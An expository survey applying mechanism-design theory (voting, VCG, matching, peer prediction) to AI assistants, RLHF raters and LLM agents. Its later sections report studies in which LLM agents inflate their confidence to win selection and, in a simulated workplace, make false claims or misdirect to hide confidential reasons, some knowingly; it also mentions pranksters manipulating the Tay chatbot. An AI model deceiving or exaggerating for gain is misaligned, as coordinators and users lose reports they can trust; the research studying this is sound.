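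By the revelation principle, if no truthful procedure can reach an outcome, no procedure can reach it in equilibrium. The principle assumes that the organiser will stick to the announced rule, that participants can describe their preferences in full, and that lying has no downside in itself. It does not guarantee that the truthful equilibrium is the only one.

Voting shows how restrictive a truthfulness requirement can be. Suppose three groups each cast one vote for a maintenance day on their cluster, with ties going to the earliest day.

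| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Blue | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday |
| Green | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday |

If all three vote honestly, each day gets one vote and Monday, Green's last choice, wins. If Green votes for Tuesday instead, Tuesday wins by two votes to one. Green prefers that result, so it gains by misreporting its favourite.

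No significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) confirmed this conjecture in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, and *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* presents it as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule always picks a single winner without using chance, then either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

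The theorem depends on all of its conditions. With two options, a majority vote is truthful, since voting for the option a voter likes less can only help it win. Rules that use chance can also be truthful. If the groups drew one ballot at random and followed it, each would vote honestly, because its ballot would count only if drawn. But Tuesday would win only a third of the time, even though it beats either other day in a two-way vote. Gibbard extended his theorem to lotteries in 1978 and found that the only truthful rules are random mixtures of rules that let one person choose from a fixed menu and rules that allow just two outcomes.

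By the theorem, an opportunity to manipulate exists somewhere, but a voter still has to find it. Green, for example, needed to know how the other two would vote. The theorem does not apply to VCG because VCG does not allow all preferences. It assumes that every agent likes money and values it in the same way.

Payments do not work in every case, however. Suppose one agent holds a daytime slot on the cluster, another wants to buy it, and each knows only its own value for the slot. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can satisfy four conditions at once: each side reports honestly in equilibrium, neither loses by taking part, nobody outside adds money, and the slot changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The theorem applies when the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap, so that nobody knows in advance which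 agent values the slot more.

VCG shows where the conditions conflict. If the slot is worth 2 to the seller and 5 to the buyer, VCG keeps both honest by charging the buyer 2, the loss to the seller, and paying the seller 5, the gain to the buyer, so someone else must supply the other 3. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades don't take place. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a sale is worthwhile half the time, but under the best available procedure it takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Sales then occur 28 percent of the time and secure 84 percent of the possible gains.

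The loss depends on who owns the slot at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer found in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares in something can give it to whichever of them values it most while meeting the other three conditions. A fixed price between the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values also works if the buyer is certain to value the slot more.

### Ways round the theorems

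Some decisions limit the preferences that people can plausibly have. Suppose three groups are choosing a temperature for their machine room, and their ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each group is less happy the further the setting is from its ideal. If the operator uses the average of the reports, honest answers give 21 degrees, and the group that wants 25 can get it by reporting 37. If the operator uses the middle report, the setting is 20. The group that wants 25 cannot raise this by reporting a higher number, and a report below 20 could only lower it. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule, but the rule doesn't take into account how strongly each group feels.

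Honesty is also easy to secure when each participant cares only about its own share of several goods. Babaioff and Feige describe three students who must divide three rooms. If the students choose in a random order and each takes the best room left, nobody gains by misstating a preference.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
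| Student 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The best allocation gives each student the room with the same number, for a total of 1.7. Half the time, student 2 chooses before student 1 and takes room 1, which lowers the total to 1.5. The average loss is 0.1, and it occurs because the students are never asked how strong their preferences are. They could do better by trading rooms for money, but Babaioff and Feige had to assume that a planner who arranges such payments knows everyone's true values. They cite impossibility results that make this assumption unavoidable in their setting.

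Sometimes both sides have preferences, as when agents apply for places on clusters whose operators rank the agents. In the deferred acceptance procedure, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each agent first applies to its favourite cluster. Each cluster holds the best applications it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected agents apply to their next choice, and a cluster may drop an agent it was holding if a better one applies. Places become final only when applications stop. An agent loses nothing by trying its favourite first, because applying to another cluster later doesn't hurt its chances there. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for the applicants. The result is also stable, meaning that no agent and cluster would both prefer each other to what they got.

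The operators may still gain by lying. Suppose agent A prefers the North cluster and agent B prefers South, while North's operator prefers B and South's prefers A. Each cluster has one place. If everyone is honest, both agents get their first choice and both operators get their second. But North's operator can claim that A is unacceptable. A then applies to South, whose operator drops B to take A. B then applies to North, so North's operator gets its first choice. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always gives stable results makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides.

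A designer can also pay people according to how their reports compare with those of their peers. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree, but both can collect the money by answering "good" without looking at what they are rating. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is harder to exploit. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If half the group gives an answer that people expected from only a quarter, each person who gave it scores ln(0.50/0.25), or about 0.69. If people expected it from three quarters, the score is −0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Honest answers are rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who thinks a colleague did well expects that view to be more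 common than someone who disagrees would predict.

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) uses this method to divide a joint reward among agents who rate one another's contributions. Without it, an agent might give its peers low ratings to look better by comparison. The procedure rescales each agent's ratings to the same total and bases most of an agent's share on the ratings it receives, which its own ratings of others cannot affect. The rest of the share is the agent's truth score. These scores sum to zero, so the whole reward stays in the group.

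In Carvalho and Larson's method, honesty is only an equilibrium, and even that requires strong assumptions. Agents must start from the same beliefs, update them correctly and form their opinion of each peer independently. The group must be large enough that one rating hardly changes the overall distribution, which Carvalho and Larson consider the most demanding condition. Agents with different opinions must also make different predictions. The method therefore suits shared questions, such as how well a colleague worked, better than private needs. In the 12-hour example, A's need is no evidence about B's, so the helper has nothing to compare A's report with.

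### An assistant with several principals

A person can reveal preferences by acting as well as by answering questions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game in which one human and one assistant share a goal, but the assistant starts out uncertain what the goal is. The human therefore has a strong reason to teach the assistant accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, its principals, and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which gives each principal a reason to mislead it.

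In the main setting that Fickinger and colleagues study, each person demonstrates a task, and the robot infers what people value from the demonstrations. The possible demonstrations work like ballots, so Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies. A common learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of what it saw, which is easy to exploit. Suppose one person wants the robot to spend 2 hours a day on cleaning and another wants 5. Honest demonstrations lead to 3.5 hours, but the second person can get 5 by demonstrating 8. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in much more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against manipulation.

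People do not always gain by misleading the robot. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who demonstrated routes across a small grid. When their goals overlapped, one person's honest route was also the best response to the other's, but when the other person cared about something unrelated, a distorted route was better.

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. Somebody who demonstrates 8 hours of cleaning in their own home has to spend the day cleaning. Suppose each person makes a single choice, whose value to them is a whole number from 0 to *M*, and cares β times as much about that choice as about the robot's later one. Choosing anything but a favourite loses at least β, while influencing the robot gains at most *M*. If β is greater than *M*, honesty is best under any procedure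 the robot might use. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote with three people and three options, a person can have reason to vote strategically for one third of the possible range of preferences when β is 0, and for one ninth when β is 1.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to post racist remarks within 24 hours. The researchers suggest this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

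The required β may be unrealistically large, though. In the grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour. A useful assistant instead watches briefly and then acts for years, and the later paper's β falls as the robot does more.

Honest demonstrations can also hide the best compromise. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The researchers designed a procedure in which people take turns choosing, and the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not picked it before, so people gradually reveal their whole ranking. With *M* options, the best possible total can exceed the procedure's average total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root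 of *M* log *M*, so the guarantee is weaker with more options.

### Raters who shade their answers

Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how developers combine their ratings. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that RLHF on pooled comparisons in effect uses the Borda count, a rule that gives each option points according to its place in every ranking.

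With four answers, a rater's first choice gets 3 points and the last gets 0. Suppose two raters rank them A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Answer A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third rater moves A to last place, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined methods that estimate each rater's preferences and then combine them. In one example, answers are scored on two features, which could be detail and warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. If both rate honestly, the method selects the balanced answer, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail, the method selects the detailed answer, which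 is worth 0.75 to that rater and 0 to the other. The total value falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can remove almost all the value of the trained model.

They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with *k* raters and no restriction on their preferences, a fully truthful method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average payoff. This is a worst case, in which the method has to follow one rater whose wishes oppose everyone else's or choose between two options that hardly anyone values.

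Their partial repair resembles the thermostat rule. The method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, takes the middle weight for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. A rater may still gain a little by lying, because the estimates contain errors, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater compares more answers. The trained model also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. These guarantees require that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others, so they do not apply where more detail means less warmth, as in the example above.

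Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF. They proved that the trained model has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. If raters can pick the answer they prefer without random errors, pooled RLHF gives them no reason to misreport their preferences, just as voters have no reason to misreport when one ballot is drawn at random to decide the outcome. The proof assumes that a fixed set of features captures people's preferences and that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use.

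The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a rater gains by misstating how strongly they feel. Where Wojtowicz and colleagues find honest reporting, each comparison counts only as a vote for one side, so raters cannot exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Their result also requires the model to give each answer about as often as raters favoured it. If a developer instead makes the model always give the highest-scoring answer, the result is again something like the Borda count.

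Choosing a rater at random and giving that rater's preferred answer leaves raters no reason to lie, but it ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose nine raters slightly prefer one answer, each by 0.1, and a tenth prefers another by 5. Always giving the tenth rater's answer would be worth 5 in total, but random selection gives it only one time in ten, for an average of 1.31. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such losses have no upper limit. They also calculated the loss using real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, the last from 2,387 people. The loss was limited in all four cases because the data did not contain an intense minority facing an indifferent majority. Some people were still worse off than if the model had answered at random. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare can prevent this, but people could then gain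 extra protection by exaggerating the harm to them.

Payments could in principle restore honest reporting while still taking into account how strongly people feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) found that the standard VCG payment rule does not carry over directly, because developers also keep the new model close to the original rather than only maximising the sum of reported benefits. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests peer scoring of the kind Prelec invented, which pays raters without needing a correct answer to check them against.

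Other researchers try to detect poor ratings instead of discouraging them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters, assuming that every comparison has an underlying true preference. Both methods should catch careless raters, but they could miss a strategic rater who answers most questions well and lies only on the few that matter to them. They may also misclassify a reliable rater with unusual tastes as unreliable.

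The work on incentives shows what raters could gain by lying, but how often they lie is less clear, and a person paid by the task may not care how the model turns out. Some raters may have no settled preference and make up answers on the spot, which procedures that encourage truthful reporting cannot fix. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether the content was harmful.

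### How much each remedy depends on honest reports

Agreements need few reports when their terms have a wide margin for error. Any payment between 1 and 3 makes the scheduling agents wait on ordinary days and still lets the urgent job through. If urgency can take any value, the payment has to equal the other group's harm of 2. If the contract pays that group whatever harm it reports, the group could claim 2.9. The urgent job would still run, and the group would collect 0.9 more than it lost.

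VCG removes this temptation by sending the payment outside the pair. If the other group claims a harm of 4 to stop the job, it has to pay the 3 that the urgent group loses by waiting, which is more than the harm of 2 it would avoid. But an honest group gets no compensation for that harm, and compensation is one of the main attractions of a contract. Private preferences can also prevent agents from signing a contract. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that agents will miss some worthwhile agreements when neither side knows whether an agreement would benefit both. Whether LLM agents are honest when a rule rewards honesty is a separate, empirical question.

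Norms depend less on reported preferences, because peers respond to what a group does. If there is a moderate penalty for running jobs during the day, only a group with a real need will accept it, so accepting it is evidence of that need. This advantage disappears if peers excuse any group that says its job is urgent, because a group can then avoid the penalty by saying so even when it isn't true.

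Prosocial reward depends most on honest reports. The helper in the 12-hour example is perfectly prosocial, but A's exaggeration makes it take hours from B. Giving A and B a prosocial weight as well reduces the exaggeration without ending it, because A still gives its own payoff more weight than B's. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, an agent adds λ times the total payoff to its own. If B is honest, A does best to multiply its true need by (1 + λ)/λ, so it reports twice its need when λ is 1 and a tenth more than its need when λ is 10.

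## Whether AI agents report truthfully in practice

An agent may misreport its preferences even when the rule makes honesty its best choice, and it may tell the truth even when the rule rewards lying. When it misreports, it may be lying for gain, it may have misunderstood the rule, or its preferences may shift with its prompt. Experiments can help separate these causes. An agent that lies for gain should do so mainly where lying benefits it. One that misunderstands the rule will also misreport where doing so can only hurt it, and its reports should become more accurate when someone explains the rule better. If an agent's preferences shift with its prompt, its reports should change with the wording even when the payoffs stay the same.

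The evidence is recent and thin. Two preprints from 2026 tested language models under deferred acceptance, a matching rule that holds applications provisionally until no one submits another. The findings on other matching rules, on how to present a rule, on confidence reports and on withholding each come from a single preprint.

### Matching procedures

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash report truthfully when they rank places on behalf of applicants. In each market, five agents competed for five places. Each agent saw its own true ranking and everyone else's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. A report counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's true ranking exactly. The study ran 100 markets for each combination of model, matching rule, preferences and wording.

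One of the rules, which Boston's public schools once used, makes every acceptance final immediately. Suppose agents A and B both want a place on the North cluster most, C wants South most, and A's second choice is South. Each cluster has one place. North ranks B above A, and South ranks A above C. If A reports honestly, it loses North to B, and C's place on South is already final when A applies there. If A lists South first, it gets South. Under deferred acceptance A has no reason to do this, because South would drop C when A applied.

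Agents often misreported under the Boston rule, and many that did so got a better place than they would have if every agent had been honest. Hoshino and colleagues interpret this as deliberate manipulation. That is plausible, but comparing the results with a fully honest market does not isolate what each agent gained from its own misreport.

The agents were much less successful under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA). In ordinary deferred acceptance, a cluster may hold one agent's application, reject another agent because of it, and later reject the first agent too. EADA removes such applications and runs the procedure again. This improves the applicants' results, but an applicant can sometimes gain by lying. Even in markets where this was possible, agents that misreported often got a worse place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the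 rule or had reasoned too elaborately about one another.

| Rule | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Truthful rankings, LLM agents | Truthful rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | No | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from the two markets in which a participant can benefit from lying under EADA. Models and people received the same instructions for those two rules. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so they allow only a rough comparison with the models.

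Top trading cycles lets applicants swap the priorities they hold at different places. Gemini generally misreported more often under it than under EADA, while GPT-5.2 generally did the opposite. Nobody can gain by lying under top trading cycles, so self-interest alone does not explain Gemini's misreports there.

The average rate of truthful reports was also about four percentage points lower when the prompt described a labour market instead of school or nursery admissions. The prompt stated each agent's ranking in every case, so the change in wording affected how agents reported their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

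Some of the agents' honesty may come from their training data. No prompt named a rule or told agents that honesty was best, but in their reasoning agents named the rule and said that honesty was best. They would not know this about a newly invented rule.

### Presenting a rule so that agents understand it

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) specifically chose four older models that still make mistakes under rules that make honesty optimal. All four misreported under one such rule, deferred acceptance, in markets with four students and four schools. The researchers measured error as the share of school pairs that a student's report put in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's average error of 7.6 percent could mean that almost half its rankings had one pair in the wrong order.

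They also ran second-price auctions with three bidders. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the VCG payment rule applied to a single item. An agent that values the item at 30 should bid 30. If it bids 27 and its strongest rival bids 28, it loses an item it could have bought for 28. If it wins with 27, it pays the same price as it would have with a bid of 30.

All four models bid too low on average, and their written plans suggest why. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price auction. When a plan included a specific bid, the actual bid matched it almost exactly, so the models made the mistake when planning.

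An ascending auction makes the right choice easier to see. The price rises in steps, and each agent decides whether to stay. At a price of 20, an agent that values the item at 30 gets nothing if it leaves, and it can't do worse by staying until the price reaches 30. The economist Shengwu Li calls such a procedure obviously strategy-proof because, whenever an agent could abandon the honest plan, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. A sealed second-price auction lacks this property, because the same agent could earn a profit by bidding 27 and could earn nothing by bidding 30.

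| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed auction | Average bid minus value, ascending auction | Ranking error, plain rules | Ranking error, outcomes laid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The last column shows the effect of a text that describes what happens after each acceptance or rejection. This text cut the average ranking error from 4.2 to 1.7 percent. A shorter text, which explained that a rejection only redirects an application, cut the error to 0.2 percent. Prompting models to plan through the rounds, or to think about other participants' beliefs, made their choices worse overall.

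Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of deferred acceptance in which the models answer one simple question at a time, such as whether a given school is the student's favourite among those left. The rankings recovered from the answers contained no errors, but they were too incomplete to reveal every mistake. A check of individual decisions found that Claude made errors in 16 of 194 and Gemma in 3 of 210, while the other two models made none. These rates cannot be compared with the error rates for complete rankings, so it is unclear whether asking one question at a time helped.

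In the sealed auction, telling agents that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average distance between bid and value from 3.20 to 1.95. None of the 600 plans written under this prompt repeated the explanation. Another prompt told agents to consider the worst case for each bid. It raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 percent but did not detectably improve bids. An agent's stated plan is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation improved its bids.

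These results suggest that the models misreported because they misunderstood the task, since honesty was optimal and a better presentation often reduced the errors. The problem may shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models were already close to truthful in these tasks.

### Competing to be selected

A clear explanation cannot remove the incentive to lie when lying benefits the agent. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that report how confident they are in their answers to a coordinator, which uses only the answers with the highest reported confidence. Six agents, two each running on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again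 under different payoffs.

Agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they benefited from being selected than when the question was repeated neutrally. Of the eligible agents, 95.8 percent crossed the cutoff for selection. Because the answers and evidence were the same in both conditions, the increase is strong evidence that the agents exaggerated for gain.

A proper scoring rule pays agents for accurate probabilities and is a standard remedy for exaggeration. The researchers used the Brier score, which pays

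1 − (*r* − *y*)²

Here *r* is the reported confidence, and *y* is 1 if the answer is relevant and 0 if not. An agent whose true confidence is *q* loses (*r* − *q*)² on average by reporting *r* instead of *q*, so it does best by reporting honestly if the score is its only reward. Adding this score cut the rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

The score was not enough because an agent gets the full benefit of selection as soon as it crosses the cutoff, but loses very little by exaggerating slightly. Let *b* be the benefit of selection, *d* the exaggeration an agent needs to cross the cutoff, and η the weight of the score. The agent gains by exaggerating whenever *b* is greater than η*d*². If η is 1 and *b* is 0.04, for example, it gains whenever *d* is less than 0.2. A larger η narrows this range, but agents close enough to the cutoff still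 gain by exaggerating.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), first deducts the benefit of selection from the agent's payment. It then audits randomly chosen answers, including some that the coordinator did not select, to check whether they were relevant. Each selected agent receives credit for a relevant answer and pays for the loss its selection causes the others, as in VCG. The Brier score also rewards accurate confidence. Because only audited answers receive credits and scores, the mechanism scales these up to keep the average right. If it audits one answer in ten, it multiplies them by ten.

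Suppose there are two places, each worth 1, and three agents whose true confidence is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the agent at 0.6 reports 0.8, it displaces the agent at 0.7. Its expected credit is 0.6 but it has to pay 0.7, so it loses 0.1 on average. With η at 1, it loses another 0.04 on average through the Brier score.

The researchers tested this remedy by giving agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but left the choice to them. With the Brier score alone, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 0.8 percent under APSM. A simpler mechanism, which deducts the benefit of selection and awards the Brier score but omits the credit and the charge, reduced crossings to 2.1 percent. Its selections matched those implied by the agents' initial confidence on 92.5 percent of queries, compared with 85.5 percent under APSM.

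The crossing rate under the Brier score was higher with the calculator than without it. Agents that are better at calculating their payoffs may therefore exploit a flawed rule more, although the researchers did not design the two tests to check this.

Both remedies require the platform to know what being selected is worth to an agent. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5 percent error in that value, APSM made the right selection 46.5 percent of the time, and the simpler mechanism did so about 15 percent of the time. An outside benefit, such as publicity for the agent's developer, could restore the incentive to exaggerate. Rare audits also make payments erratic. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, more than half of queries receive no audit. APSM also does not prevent agents from colluding.

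### Preferences that shift with the prompt

An agent's reports can change even when its incentives do not. In the neutral repeat of the confidence question, agents' answers differed from their initial confidence by 0.185 on average. Zhu and colleagues found that telling bidders to be risk-averse increased the average distance between bid and value from 3.20 to 4.71, although the best bid in a second-price auction does not depend on attitudes to risk.

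The doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* claims that such shifts defeat VCG. Its proof uses an agent that prefers one outcome under its actual prompt and another under a different prompt. The thesis concludes that the agent can gain by reporting the values it would have had under the different prompt.

The proof fails because its payment formula has the wrong sign. It pays agents for the loss they cause others, whereas VCG charges them. Suppose an agent, under its actual prompt, values a Monday slot at 5 and a Tuesday slot at 3, while the other agents together value Monday at 4 and Tuesday at 1.

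| | Honest report leads to Monday | False report leads to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's true value** | 5 | 3 |
| **Loss to the others** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent's payoff under VCG** | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent's payoff with the proof's formula** | 5 | 6 |

Once a prompt has fixed an agent's values, the usual argument for honesty under VCG still applies, so the agent has no reason to misreport those values.

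The prompt may still give the agent values its user does not hold, for instance if an operator's instructions make it favour Tuesday when the user wants Monday. VCG cannot detect this error. *The Deterministic Horizon* puts the probability of such a reversal at 1.5 to 3.1 percent for four older models playing strategic games, compared with 11 to 19 percent for ordinary mistakes in play. The thesis also acknowledges that the prompt combinations for which it claims VCG fails may be rare.

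### Withholding and lying

An agent can keep information private without saying anything false. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a workplace where this is difficult. Personal agents have to divide two tasks among four employees. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidence that they avoid working with Bob because of harassment, but one of them has to join him on his task. Their agents read these messages and have instructions not to reveal private information. Another agent repeatedly asks them to explain their choice of task.

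An agent can withhold its reason, which leaves the others uninformed, or it can deceive them, which means trying to give them a false belief. It may make a false claim, for example that Alice is well prepared for the other task when her messages show that she is not. It may also misdirect by presenting something true as its reason when its real reason is different. The agent could instead disclose the real reason, or concede and accept the task with Bob.

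The main experiment included 140 agents running on seven open-weight models. Nobody told the agents to deceive. Of the 135 that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 only misdirected. The other 28 did not deceive anyone, and most of them declined to explain. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false.

Stronger confidentiality instructions made agents disclose less but did not make them more honest. Without such an instruction, 71 percent of agents disclosed that they wanted to avoid Bob. This fell to 29 percent with the standard instruction and 1 percent with a stricter one. The share of agents that did not deceive was 38 percent without the instruction, 20 percent with the standard one and 21 percent with the stricter one. Telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims either, which 30 of 100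 agents made with that instruction and 28 of 100 made without it.

Two closed models made false claims less often, Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. But when Taraz and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a movable meeting that it could use as an excuse, it presented the meeting as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. That test also had a stricter confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the difference. All these results come from variations on one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere.

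The agents were usually open about which task they wanted but deceptive about why. A matching procedure that collects only rankings would give them fewer opportunities to lie this way. It would also have to settle the conflict over tasks, because only 16 of the 70 runs in the main experiment ended with a valid assignment. Agents sometimes proposed a coin flip, but the others usually refused. Two flips took place, and after one of them the loser kept claiming the task it had lost.

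## How much communication cooperation needs

The workplace agents that Taraz and colleagues tested could talk to one another but usually failed to divide the tasks. Communication can fail because agents have more to say than they can exchange, because messages arrive too late to act on, or because listeners have no reason to believe them. A channel with more capacity or less delay helps with the first two problems, but it does not give listeners a reason to believe the messages.

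### How much agents must say

The two scheduling agents could settle their contract by exchanging one number, the payment *t*. Dividing several things at once can require far more communication. Suppose agents A and B must divide a Monday slot and a Tuesday slot on the cluster, and A's project gains most if it runs on both days.

| | Monday only | Tuesday only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's value** | 4 | 2 | 9 |
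| **B's value** | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Giving A both slots produces a total of 9, and every other division produces 7. The agents could not discover this by comparing values for single slots, because B values each slot more than A does.

Nisan and Segal proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that finds the best division must also reveal a price for every bundle of items. Suppose B holds both slots and offers Monday for 4, Tuesday for 2 and the pair for 8. A gains 1 by buying the pair and nothing by buying a single slot. B ends with 8 if it sells the pair and with 7 if it sells one slot or none. Both agents do best when A buys the pair, and the payment only moves value between them, so no other division can have a higher total. If one bundle had no price, the agents could not rule out that trading it would give a higher total.

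Two slots make three bundles, and *L* slots make 2^*L* − 1, so ten slots need 1,023 prices and thirty need more than a billion. Nisan and Segal found that agents willing to accept an imperfect division still need exponential communication to guarantee a larger share of the possible value than they would get by auctioning all the items as one lot. An earlier draft, *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2003), concluded that finding the best division also takes exponential communication when an extra item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it.

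The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that with prices, people don't have to share everything they know, and Segal presents the theorem as a formal version of this idea. With many bundles, though, there are too many prices to state. The theorem applies even when agents are perfectly honest, and it covers the worst case, in which they may value bundles in any pattern. If the value of a slot never depended on which other slots an agent had, each agent would need to report only *L* numbers. VCG, the payment rule that charges agents for the loss they cause others, makes honesty the best choice, but it needs each agent's value for every possible outcome, so it could be unusable with thirty slots.

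The number of agents matters too. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied *N* agents who face *M* tasks and must form an estimate for each, such as how well a plan will turn out. They exchange messages until their estimates are very likely to lie within ε of one another. Nayebi's lower bound on the number of bits they need grows in proportion to

*M N*² log(1/ε)

With 10 tasks, an ε of 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 1,660 for 5 agents and 166,000 for 50, so ten times as many agents multiply the bound by 100. Because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, only the ratio between the two totals is meaningful. Greater precision raises the bound much less, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it.

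This is a worst-case result, meaning that for some tasks and starting beliefs, every procedure needs this many bits. Ordinary tasks may need far fewer.

Growth with the square of *N* also looks too steep for the example in Nayebi's proof. Each agent in that example holds a private number, and the group has to estimate a quantity proportional to the sum. The proof works out how many bits any two agents need and adds this up over all pairs, but a single message can serve many pairs. If 49 agents send suitably rounded numbers to the fiftieth, which adds them up and sends back the total, the group can finish all ten tasks with about 14,000 bits. Five agents can do it with about 760, so the number of bits grows about 19-fold instead of 100-fold. Some other task might still require bits in proportion to *N*², but this proof does not establish that.

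Differences in agents' initial beliefs may be a larger obstacle. Scott Aaronson showed that two agents with the same initial beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on how many situations are possible. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared beliefs, and the upper limit on the communication the resulting procedure needs grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion possible situations. Because the result is only an upper limit, a better procedure might need much less communication.

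### Agreeing on a bad choice

Agents can also stop talking too soon. Suppose two scheduling agents can merge their jobs only if their groups' data are in the same format. Each group uses one of two formats with equal probability, and each agent knows only its own group's format. Both agents therefore put the chance of a match at 50 percent. If they exchange only these estimates and stop because they agree, they learn nothing about whether the formats match. If one agent named its format instead, the other would know whether they match.

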